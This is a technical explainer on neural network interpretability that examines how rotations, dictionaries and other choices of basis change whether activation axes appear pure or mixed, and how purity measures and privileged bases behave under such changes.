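# How the choice of basis affects whether concepts look pure or mixed in neural network activations

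## Activations, axes and concepts

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, want to know which concepts these vectors represent, such as whether the photograph contains a dog or the sentence is in French. To read a vector, they must first choose axes, which are directions along which to measure it. Each number in the list is already a measurement along one axis, but there are infinitely many other sets of axes to choose from. An axis looks pure, or monosemantic, if it responds only to dogs, and mixed, or polysemantic, if it responds to both dogs and bridges. The same vectors can yield pure axes under one choice and mixed axes under another.

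### From input to activation vector

A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result separately. For example, a layer of three units might have weights (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and constants 0, 0 and 0.5. Given the input (1, 2), the results are 3, −1 and 1.5 before the nonlinear function is applied. A common nonlinearity, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation vector is (3, 0, 1.5). In symbols, *h* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where the matrix *W* holds the weights and *b* the constants.

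A neuron is a coordinate that goes through the nonlinearity by itself. The vector (3, 0, 1.5) is a point in a three-dimensional space, and a different input gives a different point. In a large language model, the space has thousands of dimensions, and a data set gives a cloud of points.

### Where in a transformer one can read

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Leaving normalisation aside, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ as a sum:

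*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention block brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) then processes each position separately, computing *W*₂σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂, where σ is the nonlinearity.

Activations can therefore be read in four places. The residual stream is the running sum, and no nonlinearity acts on its coordinates one at a time. The MLP activations are the values σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁), in a space usually much wider than the residual stream. Only these coordinates are neurons in the sense above. The MLP outputs are the MLP activations after *W*₂ projects them back to the width of the residual stream. The attention outputs have the same width and are also added to the residual stream.

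A result at one site does not carry over to another just because the vectors have equal length. Directions in the residual stream have the same number of entries at every layer, for example 4,096, and researchers often take a direction from one layer and use it unchanged at another. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this assumes a correspondence between the two spaces that researchers should state and justify.

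### Bases, rotations and dictionaries

A basis is a set of axes, one per dimension, that gives every vector a unique set of coordinates. A network's native basis is the one its own coordinates use. A rotation uses an orthogonal matrix to replace the native basis with another set of perpendicular, unit-length axes, and it preserves the lengths of activation vectors and the angles between them.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the first responds to cats and the second to cars. A picture of a cat gives (2, 0) and a picture of a car gives (0, 2). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that they point along (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the coordinates become about (1.41, −1.41) for the cat picture and (1.41, 1.41) for the car picture. Each vector still has length 2 and the two are still at right angles, but both axes now respond to both concepts, with the first measuring "cat plus car" and the second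 "car minus cat".

If the network had instead placed its cat direction along (1, 1) and its car direction along (−1, 1), both neurons would have looked mixed, and a rotation would have aligned each concept with its own axis without losing information. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use such a 45-degree rotation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to argue that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system, whereas the angles between concept directions do not.

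Most people would say that "cat" is a concept and "cat plus car" is not. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly this example in trying to define what a network represents, but does not settle on a single definition. Lengths and angles give no reason to prefer one pair of axes over another, since a rotation preserves them. The reason must come from the words people use to describe the data, from the statistics of the activations (cats and cars seldom share a picture, so the points lie along two lines), or from the nonlinearity, which acts on some axes and not on others.

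An overcomplete dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so it is not a basis. A simple example is three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. Because they sum to zero, adding the same amount to all three coefficients of a vector leaves the vector unchanged, so every vector can be written in infinitely many ways. Choosing one requires a further rule, usually sparsity, which favors representations with few nonzero coefficients.

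### Six ways of choosing axes

Two common choices of axes use neither labels nor recorded activations. The first is the layer's own coordinates, or neurons, where each axis is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. At sites such as the residual stream, these coordinates are not strictly neurons. The second is random directions, drawn either one at a time or together as a random rotation of the whole space. They contain no information about the network, so they are useful as a control.

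Another three use activations but no labels:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. It is fast and exact, but nothing guarantees that a concept accounts for much variance or that concepts lie at right angles.
- Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes along which the data are least Gaussian, on the assumption that the activations are linear mixtures of statistically independent sources. In its classical form it finds no more sources than there are dimensions.
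- Sparse dictionaries describe each activation vector with a few active features out of a large learned set. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild the activations from such features, and its dictionary is normally overcomplete.

To build a linear probe, a researcher labels which inputs contain a concept and fits a linear classifier or regression to the activations. The probe's weight vector serves as the axis for that concept. Probes do well on the concept they target, as Barez and colleagues note, but they cannot find a concept that nobody has labeled.

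Rotation affects these choices differently. Rotating the whole cloud of activations rotates PCA's directions with it, so every input keeps the same PCA values. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error also stays the same if its weights rotate too. A neuron's values can change, however, because its axis stays fixed while the data move. Multiplying one coordinate by ten will probably change PCA's directions relative to the data, because PCA ranks directions by variance. Yao and colleagues sort many common measurements by which changes of axes preserve them, and find that rotation and uniform scaling preserve angles and cosines but a general linear map does not.

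### Concepts as directions

All six methods look for straight lines in activation space. The assumption behind this is the linear representation hypothesis, which Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit Elhage and colleagues with popularising. It holds that a network represents concepts as directions, so that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum,

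*h* ≈ *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + *x*₃*w*₃ + …

in which *w*₁ is the direction of the first concept and *x*₁ measures how strongly it is present. The concept itself may be a complicated function of the input; only the step from concepts to activations has to be linear. "Concept" here means a unit of information that recurs across inputs, and it need not be one for which people have a word.

The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses has a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples: days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral in several models, and some recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric layers. The weak version, that some concepts have directions, has much support and is almost impossible to refute, since anyone can say that a counterexample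 is one of the concepts without a direction.

How a concept is defined also affects whether it looks linear. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small transformer that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes for black against white stones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, which could have been mistaken for evidence of a non-linear code. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 percent. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is definite only when it specifies the model, site, concept and data, which seems right. A claim of purity should specify at least these, along with the axes and the measure of purity.

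### Superposition and polysemanticity

A layer can have no more mutually perpendicular concept directions than it has dimensions. In superposition, the layer stores more concepts than that by using directions that are not all perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces can fit many such directions, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. However, reading along one concept's direction also picks up a little of every other active concept that overlaps with it, which is called interference.

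Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in 2022 in very small networks that had to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rarer features are less often active at the same time, so they interfere less when they share dimensions.

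An even smaller case from Shi and colleagues can be worked out by hand. Two concepts, each present independently with probability *p*, share one dimension in opposite directions, so that *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. The positive part of *h* estimates the first concept, and the positive part of −*h* estimates the second. These estimates are wrong only when both concepts are present, and they recover a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each concept's variance, about 95 percent at *p* = 0.05. The best linear readout recovers 50 percent however rare the concepts are, so poor performance by a linear probe is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

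With more concepts than neurons, some neurons must be mixed, but neurons can also be mixed without superposition. The rotated cat and car directions, for example, give two mixed neurons with only two concepts in two dimensions. Training can also produce mixed neurons. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. They found that random initialisation can start several features on the same neuron, where regularisation or noise then keeps them. Mixed neurons may also be useful to a network. It can multiply two numbers using the identity *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4, and units that track *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* will look polysemantic to anyone who expects *x* and *y*.

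*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists off-axis directions, redundancy caused by training noise, and superposition as rival explanations of mixed neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in a trained model. If the concepts are few and perpendicular but off the axes, some rotation gives each concept its own axis, and the task is to find that rotation. Under superposition, there are more concepts than axes, so no basis can give each concept its own axis, and one needs an overcomplete dictionary. Success with a dictionary doesn't prove superposition, however, because dictionary learning can also recover interpretable features when there is no superposition.

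Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for neurons that respond to several things. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term to work by Rigotti and colleagues on the prefrontal cortex, where single cells encode combinations of variables in a complex task. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats it as the usual neuroscientific word for polysemanticity, but the two terms match only loosely, because mixing can be linear or non-linear. A cell that responds to *a* + *b* mixes linearly, and given enough such cells with different weights, a linear change of axes separates *a* from *b*. If a cell responds to *a* only when *b* is present, its response is non-linear and can't be written as a weighted sum of the two. Non-linear mixing raises the dimension of the population's activity, and *Distributed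 processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that the number of distinctions a linear readout can draw grows exponentially with that dimension. Mixing may therefore serve a purpose quite different from saving space.

### Whose property is purity?

Yao and colleagues propose a test for whether a measurement describes the function a network computes or only a particular set of weights. If the weights can be altered without changing the function, and the measurement changes, then it describes only those weights. In ordinary dot-product attention, for example, one can apply any invertible matrix to the query vectors and its inverse transpose to the key vectors. Every output stays the same, but the angles among the keys can change. MLP activations allow less freedom, because rotating them just before the ReLU would in general change what the network computes. This gives neurons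 some claim to be a "privileged basis". Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained set of weights is a fact, but they ask anyone who generalises from it to show that it recurs across training runs. Whether a researcher finds an axis pure or mixed may therefore depend partly on the choice of axes as well as on the network.

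## What it means for an axis to be pure, and how purity is measured

People who call a set of axes pure may mean that each axis responds to only one concept, or that each concept activates only one axis. A set of axes can have either property without the other.

### Concepts per axis and axes per concept

Suppose a layer has three axes, two of which respond only to dogs and one only to bridges. Every axis is pure, but the dog concept occupies two of them. In another layer, one axis reads 1 for a dog, 2 for a bridge and 3 for both, and a second axis never responds. Each concept occupies only one axis, but they share it, so that axis is as mixed as it could be.

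Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, gave each property a score. They train a model to predict every concept from all the axes, and record how important axis *i* is for predicting concept *j*. Dividing an axis's importances by their sum gives shares *P*ᵢⱼ, which add up to 1 over the concepts. Dividing a concept's importances by their sum gives shares *Q*ᵢⱼ, which add up to 1 over the axes. Then

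disentanglement of axis *i*: *D*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ log *P*ᵢⱼ

completeness of concept *j*: *C*ⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ *Q*ᵢⱼ log *Q*ᵢⱼ

The base of the logarithm is the number of concepts in the first formula and the number of axes in the second, which keeps both scores between 0 and 1. An axis that matters for only one concept has disentanglement 1, and an axis that matters equally for all of them has disentanglement 0. In the three-axis layer, every axis has disentanglement 1, but the dog concept is split evenly over two of the three axes, so its completeness is 1 − log₃ 2, or about 0.37. In the two-axis layer, both concepts have completeness 1 and the active axis has disentanglement 0. Ridgeway and Mozer independently proposed the same two measures under the names modularity and compactness, according to *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022).

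To call an axis monosemantic is to make a claim about disentanglement. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes disentanglement as requiring a mapping in which no two concepts share a neuron.

The two scores also differ in language models. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The dictionary features had high disentanglement and low completeness. Most features responded to only one of the four concepts, but a probe generally needed about ten features before its performance on a concept stopped improving. Because the study tested only four concepts, a feature that also responded to other concepts could still look pure.

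Some concepts cannot be represented on one axis in any basis. For example, a network may store the direction an object faces, an angle θ, as cos θ on one axis and sin θ on another. Any rotated axis in that plane has the value cos(θ − φ) for some fixed φ, which is the same at two different angles, so no single axis determines θ. Eastwood and Williams found such axes in models trained on pictures of a teapot seen from all sides.

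Purity also depends on which concepts are on the list. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electrical circuit, where voltage equals current times resistance. An axis that tracks voltage is pure if the list contains voltage, and mixed if the list contains only current and resistance. Both descriptions of the circuit are correct, and we cannot tell from the activations alone which one to use.

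### Two concepts and one rotation

Let A and B be independent concepts, each present with probability 0.1. A present concept counts as 1 and an absent one as 0, and the activation vector is (A, B). A rotation by 45 degrees replaces the two native axes with *u* = (A + B)/√2 and *v* = (B − A)/√2. Only four kinds of input exist:

| Concepts present | Share of inputs | Native coordinates | *u* | *v* |
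|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 81% | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 9% | (1, 0) | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| B only | 9% | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| both | 1% | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 |

The native axes are perfectly pure. The axis *u* is active in 19 percent of inputs and A is present in 10 percent, so only 53 percent (0.1/0.19) of the inputs that activate *u* contain A. Anyone who inspected *u* alone would call it mixed.

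The rotation has destroyed no information. Because *u* − *v* = √2 A, a probe with weights 1/√2 on *u* and −1/√2 on *v* recovers A exactly. But each rotated axis matters equally for both concepts, so disentanglement and completeness both fall from 1 to 0. Eastwood and Williams accept that their scores depend on rotation, and warn that the scores become arbitrary when the distribution of the concepts looks the same from every direction. The distribution here does not look the same from every direction, so ICA can recover the native axes. PCA cannot, because A and B have equal variance.

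### Overlap with a labeled concept

One common measure compares two sets of inputs: those on which the axis is strongly active, and those that contain the concept. Intersection over union (IoU) is the size of their overlap divided by the size of the two sets together:

IoU = |active ∩ concept| / |active ∪ concept|

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied intersection over union (IoU) to image networks, using pictures in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,197 concepts. They counted a unit as active at the 0.5 percent of image positions where its value was highest, and called it a detector of a concept if the IoU between its active positions and the concept's marked pixels exceeded 0.04.

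Rotation can change this measure. If any nonzero value counts as active, the IoU with A is 1 on the native axis and 0.53 on *u*. Bau and colleagues found that rotating a layer reduced the number of concepts that its axes matched, without changing what the layer could distinguish.

A concept missing from the list cannot produce a match, so a pure unit may look meaningless. The fixed threshold also lowers the scores of units that detect common concepts. If a concept covers 10 percent of all positions, even a perfect detector that counts as active at only 0.5 percent of positions has an IoU of 0.005/0.1 = 0.05, barely above the cutoff. Because Bau and colleagues keep only the best label for each unit, a unit that detects both dogs and bridges counts as a detector of only one of them.

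Overlap scores simpler than IoU are worse because they can rate a label that is too broad or too narrow as highly as the right one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the score is the share of active cases that contain the concept, "animal" does as well as "pet", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" also matches "pet" if the score is the share of the concept's pictures that activate the neuron, since both dogs do. IoU gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. Perhaps the most common check is to show people the most strongly activating pictures and ask whether a label fits. This measures only the share of active cases that contain the concept, so it favors labels that are too broad.

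Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for measures. In one, they deleted half of a concept's labels at random, and in the other, they added as many false labels as there were true ones. Each time, they checked whether the score fell. Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests, including IoU and correlation.

### Best single-axis correlation

The correlation between an axis *a* and a concept *c* is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

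*r*(*a*, *c*) = Cov(*a*, *c*) / (σₐ σ_c)

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average, over all concepts, of each concept's largest absolute correlation with any axis. Some versions also require each concept to be matched to a different axis.

In the example, A and *u* both have variance 0.09, and their covariance is 0.09/√2. Their correlation is therefore 1/√2, so the best correlation between A and any single axis falls from 1 to about 0.71. For a rotation by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the best correlation is the larger of cos θ and sin θ, which is lowest at 45 degrees. By contrast, rotation does not change the accuracy of a linear regression on all the axes. Joshi and colleagues point out that such a regression cannot distinguish aligned axes from a linear mixture of them.

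Correlation needs no threshold for when an axis counts as active. In Oikarinen and colleagues' comparison on neurons with known functions, it separated right explanations from wrong ones better than any other measure. But concepts often occur together, which can make a mixed axis look almost pure. If A and B have correlation ρ with each other, the correlation of A with *u* rises to √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.95 at ρ = 0.8, although *u* is as mixed as before. In simulations by Joshi and colleagues, mixed axes reached an MCC of up to 0.97 in this way.

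Searching many axes also produces high correlations by luck. Joshi and colleagues obtained an MCC of 0.83 from pure noise when there were half as many axes as inputs. They estimate that the chance level grows as √(2 ln *m* / *n*) for *m* axes and *n* inputs. With 4,096 axes and 500 inputs, this is about 0.18, so the inflation is worst in very small samples.

### Probes limited to a few axes

A *k*-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most *k* axes. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained such probes on the neurons of seven language models for more than 100 concepts. They scored each probe by precision *P*, the share of its positive predictions that are right, and recall *R*, the share of true cases it finds, combined as

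F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The concept is concentrated if one axis is enough, and probably spread out if performance keeps rising with *k*. The test is therefore more a measure of completeness than of disentanglement.

Rotation doesn't affect the performance of a probe that can use every axis, since its weight vector can rotate too, but it can affect a probe limited to a few axes. In the example, a probe on one native axis gets an F1 of 1. After the rotation, a probe on *u* alone gets 0.69 by predicting A whenever *u* is positive. A probe on *v* alone gets 0.95 by predicting A whenever *v* is negative. It makes no false predictions and misses only the 1 percent of inputs that contain both concepts. The rotation therefore seems severe when measured by correlation but mild when measured by the best one-axis probe. Plain accuracy would hide most of the difference, since a classifier that always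 predicts "absent" is right 90 percent of the time.

Searching thousands of axes for the best *k* is hard, so researchers usually rank the axes first. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, ranks features by how much their mean activation differs between inputs with and without the concept. In the two-concept example, *u* and *v* would tie on the absolute value of this difference, although *v* is a far better probe.

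Axes can be pure even when the score at *k* = 1 is low. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Each neuron is pure, but a probe for living female soccer players needs all three. A mixed axis can also get a high score. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest came from section titles, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score.

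### Auto-interpretability scores

Labels limit all the measures so far to concepts somebody has thought of. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the labels with explanations written by a language model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe and extend the procedure:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and record the axis's activation at every token.
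2. Show a language model passages in which the axis is active, and have it write a short explanation, such as "American football positions".
3. Give a language model the explanation and new passages, and have it predict where the axis is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

In the original version, called simulation, the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Paulo and colleagues added versions that need less compute, in which the model answers yes or no. In detection, it judges whether a passage activates the axis. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the axis. Across 81 explanations, fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with human ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

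Rotation can change the score because a new axis responds to different passages and so gets a different explanation. Rotation can also mislead the explainer. The highest value of *u* is 1.41, on inputs that contain both A and B, so an explanation based on the top examples would be "A together with B", even though 18 of every 19 active cases contain only one of the two. Paulo and colleagues found the same kind of error in real dictionaries, where explanations written from top examples were less accurate for weaker activations.

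Researchers often take the shortcut of testing an explanation on an equal mix of top-activating and random passages, which adds to the problem. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation detected the added false labels in over 99 percent of cases under uniform sampling, but in only 60 percent with this mix.

Testing explanations on purely random passages doesn't solve the problem. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01 percent of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither, so the explanation "Socrates" gets a perfect score by correctly predicting that the feature is inactive on every passage. Zhang and Wang instead have the model rank three passages, one each with low, medium and high activation. They tested this on 80 artificial features, each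 with a correct explanation and one that swapped the feature's medium and high activations. The correct explanation scored higher on ranking for all 80 features, but on yes-or-no scores for at most 22.

The scores also favor narrow patterns in single tokens. An explanation that identifies the right token but omits its context can score well on fuzzing, particularly if the token is common, but noticeably worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues used passages of only 32 tokens, and they expected features that depend on longer contexts to get poor explanations. An axis that responds to the word "the" may therefore score higher than one that responds to a theme that spans a whole page.

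None of these scores measures how an axis affects the network's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of its inputs. Conversely, Mueller and colleagues found that strengthening the feature most closely correlated with one concept often changed several others as well.

### Excess kurtosis

Excess kurtosis needs neither labels nor explanations. It measures how heavy the tails of an axis's distribution are. For an axis *a* with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

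excess kurtosis = E[(*a* − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3

Subtracting 3 from the kurtosis makes the result zero for a Gaussian. A concept that is rarely but strongly active gives a high value, whereas a sum of many independent concepts of similar size is nearly Gaussian and gives a value near zero. A high value is therefore a hint that an axis carries few concepts.

For a concept that is present with probability *p*, the formula reduces to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 6, which is 5.11 at *p* = 0.1. Rotating the example by θ multiplies this value by cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ, so a 45-degree rotation halves it to 2.56 on both axes. If the activations are jointly Gaussian, the value is zero in every direction, so rotation has no effect.

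Excess kurtosis depends on how rare a concept is as well as on how pure the axis is. A pure axis for a concept present in about 21 percent of inputs has a value of zero, and one for a concept present in half of inputs has a value of −2. An axis that equally mixes two concepts, each present in 1 percent of inputs, has a value of 47.5, more than nine times that of the pure axis for A. The measure is useful for comparing bases on the same activations, but a high value on one axis is, by itself, weak evidence that the axis is pure. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes another score that needs no concept labels.

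### Axes with two signs

ReLU neurons and the features of a standard sparse autoencoder never have negative activations. Values along residual stream coordinates, principal components, independent components and random directions can be positive or negative, so a researcher must decide whether to ignore negative values, take their absolute values, or interpret the two sides of the axis separately.

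Whether *v* looks pure can depend on whether its positive and negative sides are measured separately or together. The positive side is active only when B is present without A, so every active case contains B, and these cases make up 90 percent of all cases of B. The same is true of the negative side with A and B swapped. Taking absolute values combines the two sides, so half of the active cases contain B and the other half contain A.

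| Axis and reading | Active cases that contain B | Cases of B caught | IoU with B | Correlation with B | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| native axis for B | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 5.11 |
| *u* | 53% | 100% | 0.53 | 0.71 | 2.56 |
| *v*, absolute value | 50% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| *v*, positive side only | 100% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 6.21 |

The positive side of *v* even has a higher excess kurtosis than the native axis, because B without A is rarer than B. Reading the two sides separately works well here only because the concepts rarely coincide. If each were present half the time, the positive side would detect only half the cases of B. This method suits the opposite pairs of rare features that Elhage and colleagues found in their small networks.

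Auto-interpretability researchers often choose how to handle negative activations without much discussion. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, follow Bills and colleagues in setting negative activations to zero before passing them to the language model. If both sides of an axis are meaningful, this discards one of them. Splitting every axis into a positive and a negative half keeps both sides but doubles the number of candidates, which makes a chance match more likely, so any control basis should be split the same way.

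### What counts as a reversal

A reversal is a change of basis that flips a verdict or a ranking while the network, reading site, data, concepts, measure and treatment of signs stay fixed. A verdict flips when the score crosses a threshold between "mixed" and "pure" that the researcher chose beforehand, and a ranking flips when a basis that scored below a rival scores above it after a change of axes, or vice versa.

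Suppose we measure purity by the best correlation with A and count axes as pure if they score at least 0.8. Rotating the native axes by 20 degrees weakens the effect, lowering the score from 1 to 0.94, but the verdict doesn't reverse until about 37 degrees. At 45 degrees the score is 0.71, so with a threshold of 0.6, no rotation reverses the verdict. If we rank bases instead, a rival basis that scores 0.9 would rank below the native axes but above *u* and *v*.

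Many published comparisons change more than the basis. Comparing MLP neurons with a dictionary trained on the residual stream also changes where in the network activations are read, so the activation vectors themselves differ. Paulo and colleagues found slightly higher explanation scores for dictionaries trained on the residual stream than for ones trained on MLP outputs, so the location can account for part of a difference. Replacing a basis with an overcomplete dictionary also increases the number of axes. In simulations by Joshi and colleagues, the disentanglement score of a linearly mixed code rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of axes per concept increased from 1.5 to ten, although the code stayed mixed.

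Changing the purity measure can reverse a ranking of models even when their axes stay the same. Eastwood and Williams compared two image models, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a variant called β-VAE. When they computed the disentanglement score with a linear predictor, the VAE scored 0.67 and the β-VAE 0.66. With random forests, the β-VAE scored 0.90 and the VAE 0.86. These gaps are small, but measures can disagree much more. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the usual interpretability measures for vision dictionaries did not correlate with one another or with an auto-interpretability score.

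New data can have the same effect. In the smallest Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues studied a neuron that responded to many unrelated word sequences in a sample of 300 million tokens. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who saw only those 20 examples would have called the neuron nearly pure.

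## What makes a basis privileged: nonlinearities, normalisation and the optimiser

Researchers who examine neurons, rather than some rotation of them, usually justify this by calling the neuron basis privileged. A basis is privileged if something distinguishes it from its rotations, but people have used "privileged" to mean at least four different things.

| Sense | What distinguishes the axes | How to test it |
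|---|---|---|
| computational | the network's operations act on these axes separately | rotate the activations and see whether later layers can undo it |
| statistical | activations cluster along these axes, or are unusually large on them | compare these axes with random directions |
| recurrent | separately trained networks have axes with the same responses | match axes between networks, with and without a rotation |
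| conceptual | the axes match human concepts | measure purity with and without a rotation |

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, separate the last two senses. They point out that one can test whether an axis recurs without knowing what it means.

None of these senses implies the next. In an untrained layer with random weights, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, but its inputs aren't specially aligned with the neuron axes. Two networks could each have axes that are rarely but strongly active, yet share none of them because one network's axes correspond to animal species and the other's to animal colors. Every network could also contain a neuron that responds to the same mixture of dogs and bridges, so that the axis recurs without matching any one concept.

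A privileged axis can therefore be mixed. One example is the network that computes *xy* from the squares of two units, one for *x* + *y* and the other for *x* − *y*. If we rotate these axes by 45 degrees before squaring, the units hold √2 *x* and √2 *y*, and no weighted sum of their squares, 2*x*² and 2*y*², gives *xy*. The computation depends on the original axes, even though each mixes *x* and *y*. De Varda and colleagues say the same about language models. They test whether an axis carries more information about a concept than a random direction does, and an axis that passes may also carry information about other concepts.

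### Why a ReLU singles out the neurons

A network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity computes *f*(*x*) = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) use this case to explain rotation invariance. For any orthogonal matrix *O*,

*W*₂*W*₁*x* = (*W*₂*O*⁻¹)(*OW*₁)*x*

If the next layer can undo any rotation of the hidden activations, we can rotate them without changing the function the network computes. A neuron in such a network could therefore stand for any direction.

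A ReLU between the two layers prevents this. Suppose two inputs produce the values (2, −1) and (1, 0) just before the ReLU. The ReLU turns them into (2, 0) and (1, 0), which are still different. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the values become (0.71, −2.12) and (0.71, −0.71). The ReLU turns both into (0.71, 0), and no later layer can recover the difference.

Some changes of basis still leave the network's output unchanged. We can swap two neurons if we also swap their outgoing weights. We can triple a neuron's input and divide its outgoing weights by three, because ReLU(3*a*) = 3 ReLU(*a*). Flipping the input's sign doesn't work, because the ReLU would then discard the values it used to keep.

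Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which changes are harmless for several nonlinearities. They define the intertwiner group of a nonlinearity σ as the set of invertible matrices *A* for which some invertible matrix *B* satisfies

σ(*Ax*) = *B*σ(*x*) for every *x*

In other words, a change of axes before the nonlinearity must amount to some linear change after it, which the next layer can reverse.

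| Nonlinearity | Changes of axes in the group |
|---|---|
| none | every invertible matrix |
| sigmoid | permutations |
| ReLU | permutations combined with positive rescalings |
| Gaussian bump | permutations combined with sign flips |
| power, *xᵈ* | permutations combined with any nonzero rescalings |

Godfrey and colleagues also prove that the ReLU group distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. If every member of the group maps a finite set of rays from the origin onto itself, each of those rays must lie along a neuron axis, in the positive or negative direction. The ray through (1, 1), for example, lies between two axes. Repeatedly doubling the first coordinate sends it to the rays through (2, 1), (4, 1) and so on, which are all different, so no finite set of this kind can contain it.

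The group contains only changes that work for every possible input. A rotation may do less harm on the inputs a network actually receives. For instance, if all the values entering the ReLU were positive both before and after a rotation, the ReLU would leave them unchanged and the next layer could undo the rotation exactly. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much harm a rotation does in practice.

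### Rotating trained layers

Godfrey and colleagues trained a five-layer image network to about 87 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then multiplied one layer's weights and constants by a matrix *A*, froze the network up to and including that layer, and trained the later layers for 50 more passes through the data. They call the resulting loss of accuracy the rotation penalty. The later layers recovered most of the accuracy when *A* was a random permutation with random positive rescalings, but the penalty was significantly larger when *A* was a random rotation.

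Brown and colleagues ran a harsher version on the same kind of network, starting from 92 percent accuracy. They rotated the first layer at random, froze it and retrained everything after it, then did the same with the second layer and so on through the network. Retraining did not undo the rotations. Accuracy fell further with each layer, and error rose about as much as in a network whose early layers had kept random weights. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time also raised the error considerably, most of all in the deeper layers. The first few layers withstood rotation better, but this may be weak evidence about their axes, since earlier work had found that even random features can replace the early layers of an image network with little loss of accuracy.

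The rotation *O* is damaging because the weights have already adapted to the axes on which the ReLU acts. If the same fixed rotation had been there before the ReLU from the start of training, it would have done no harm, because *W*₁ could have learned to cancel it.

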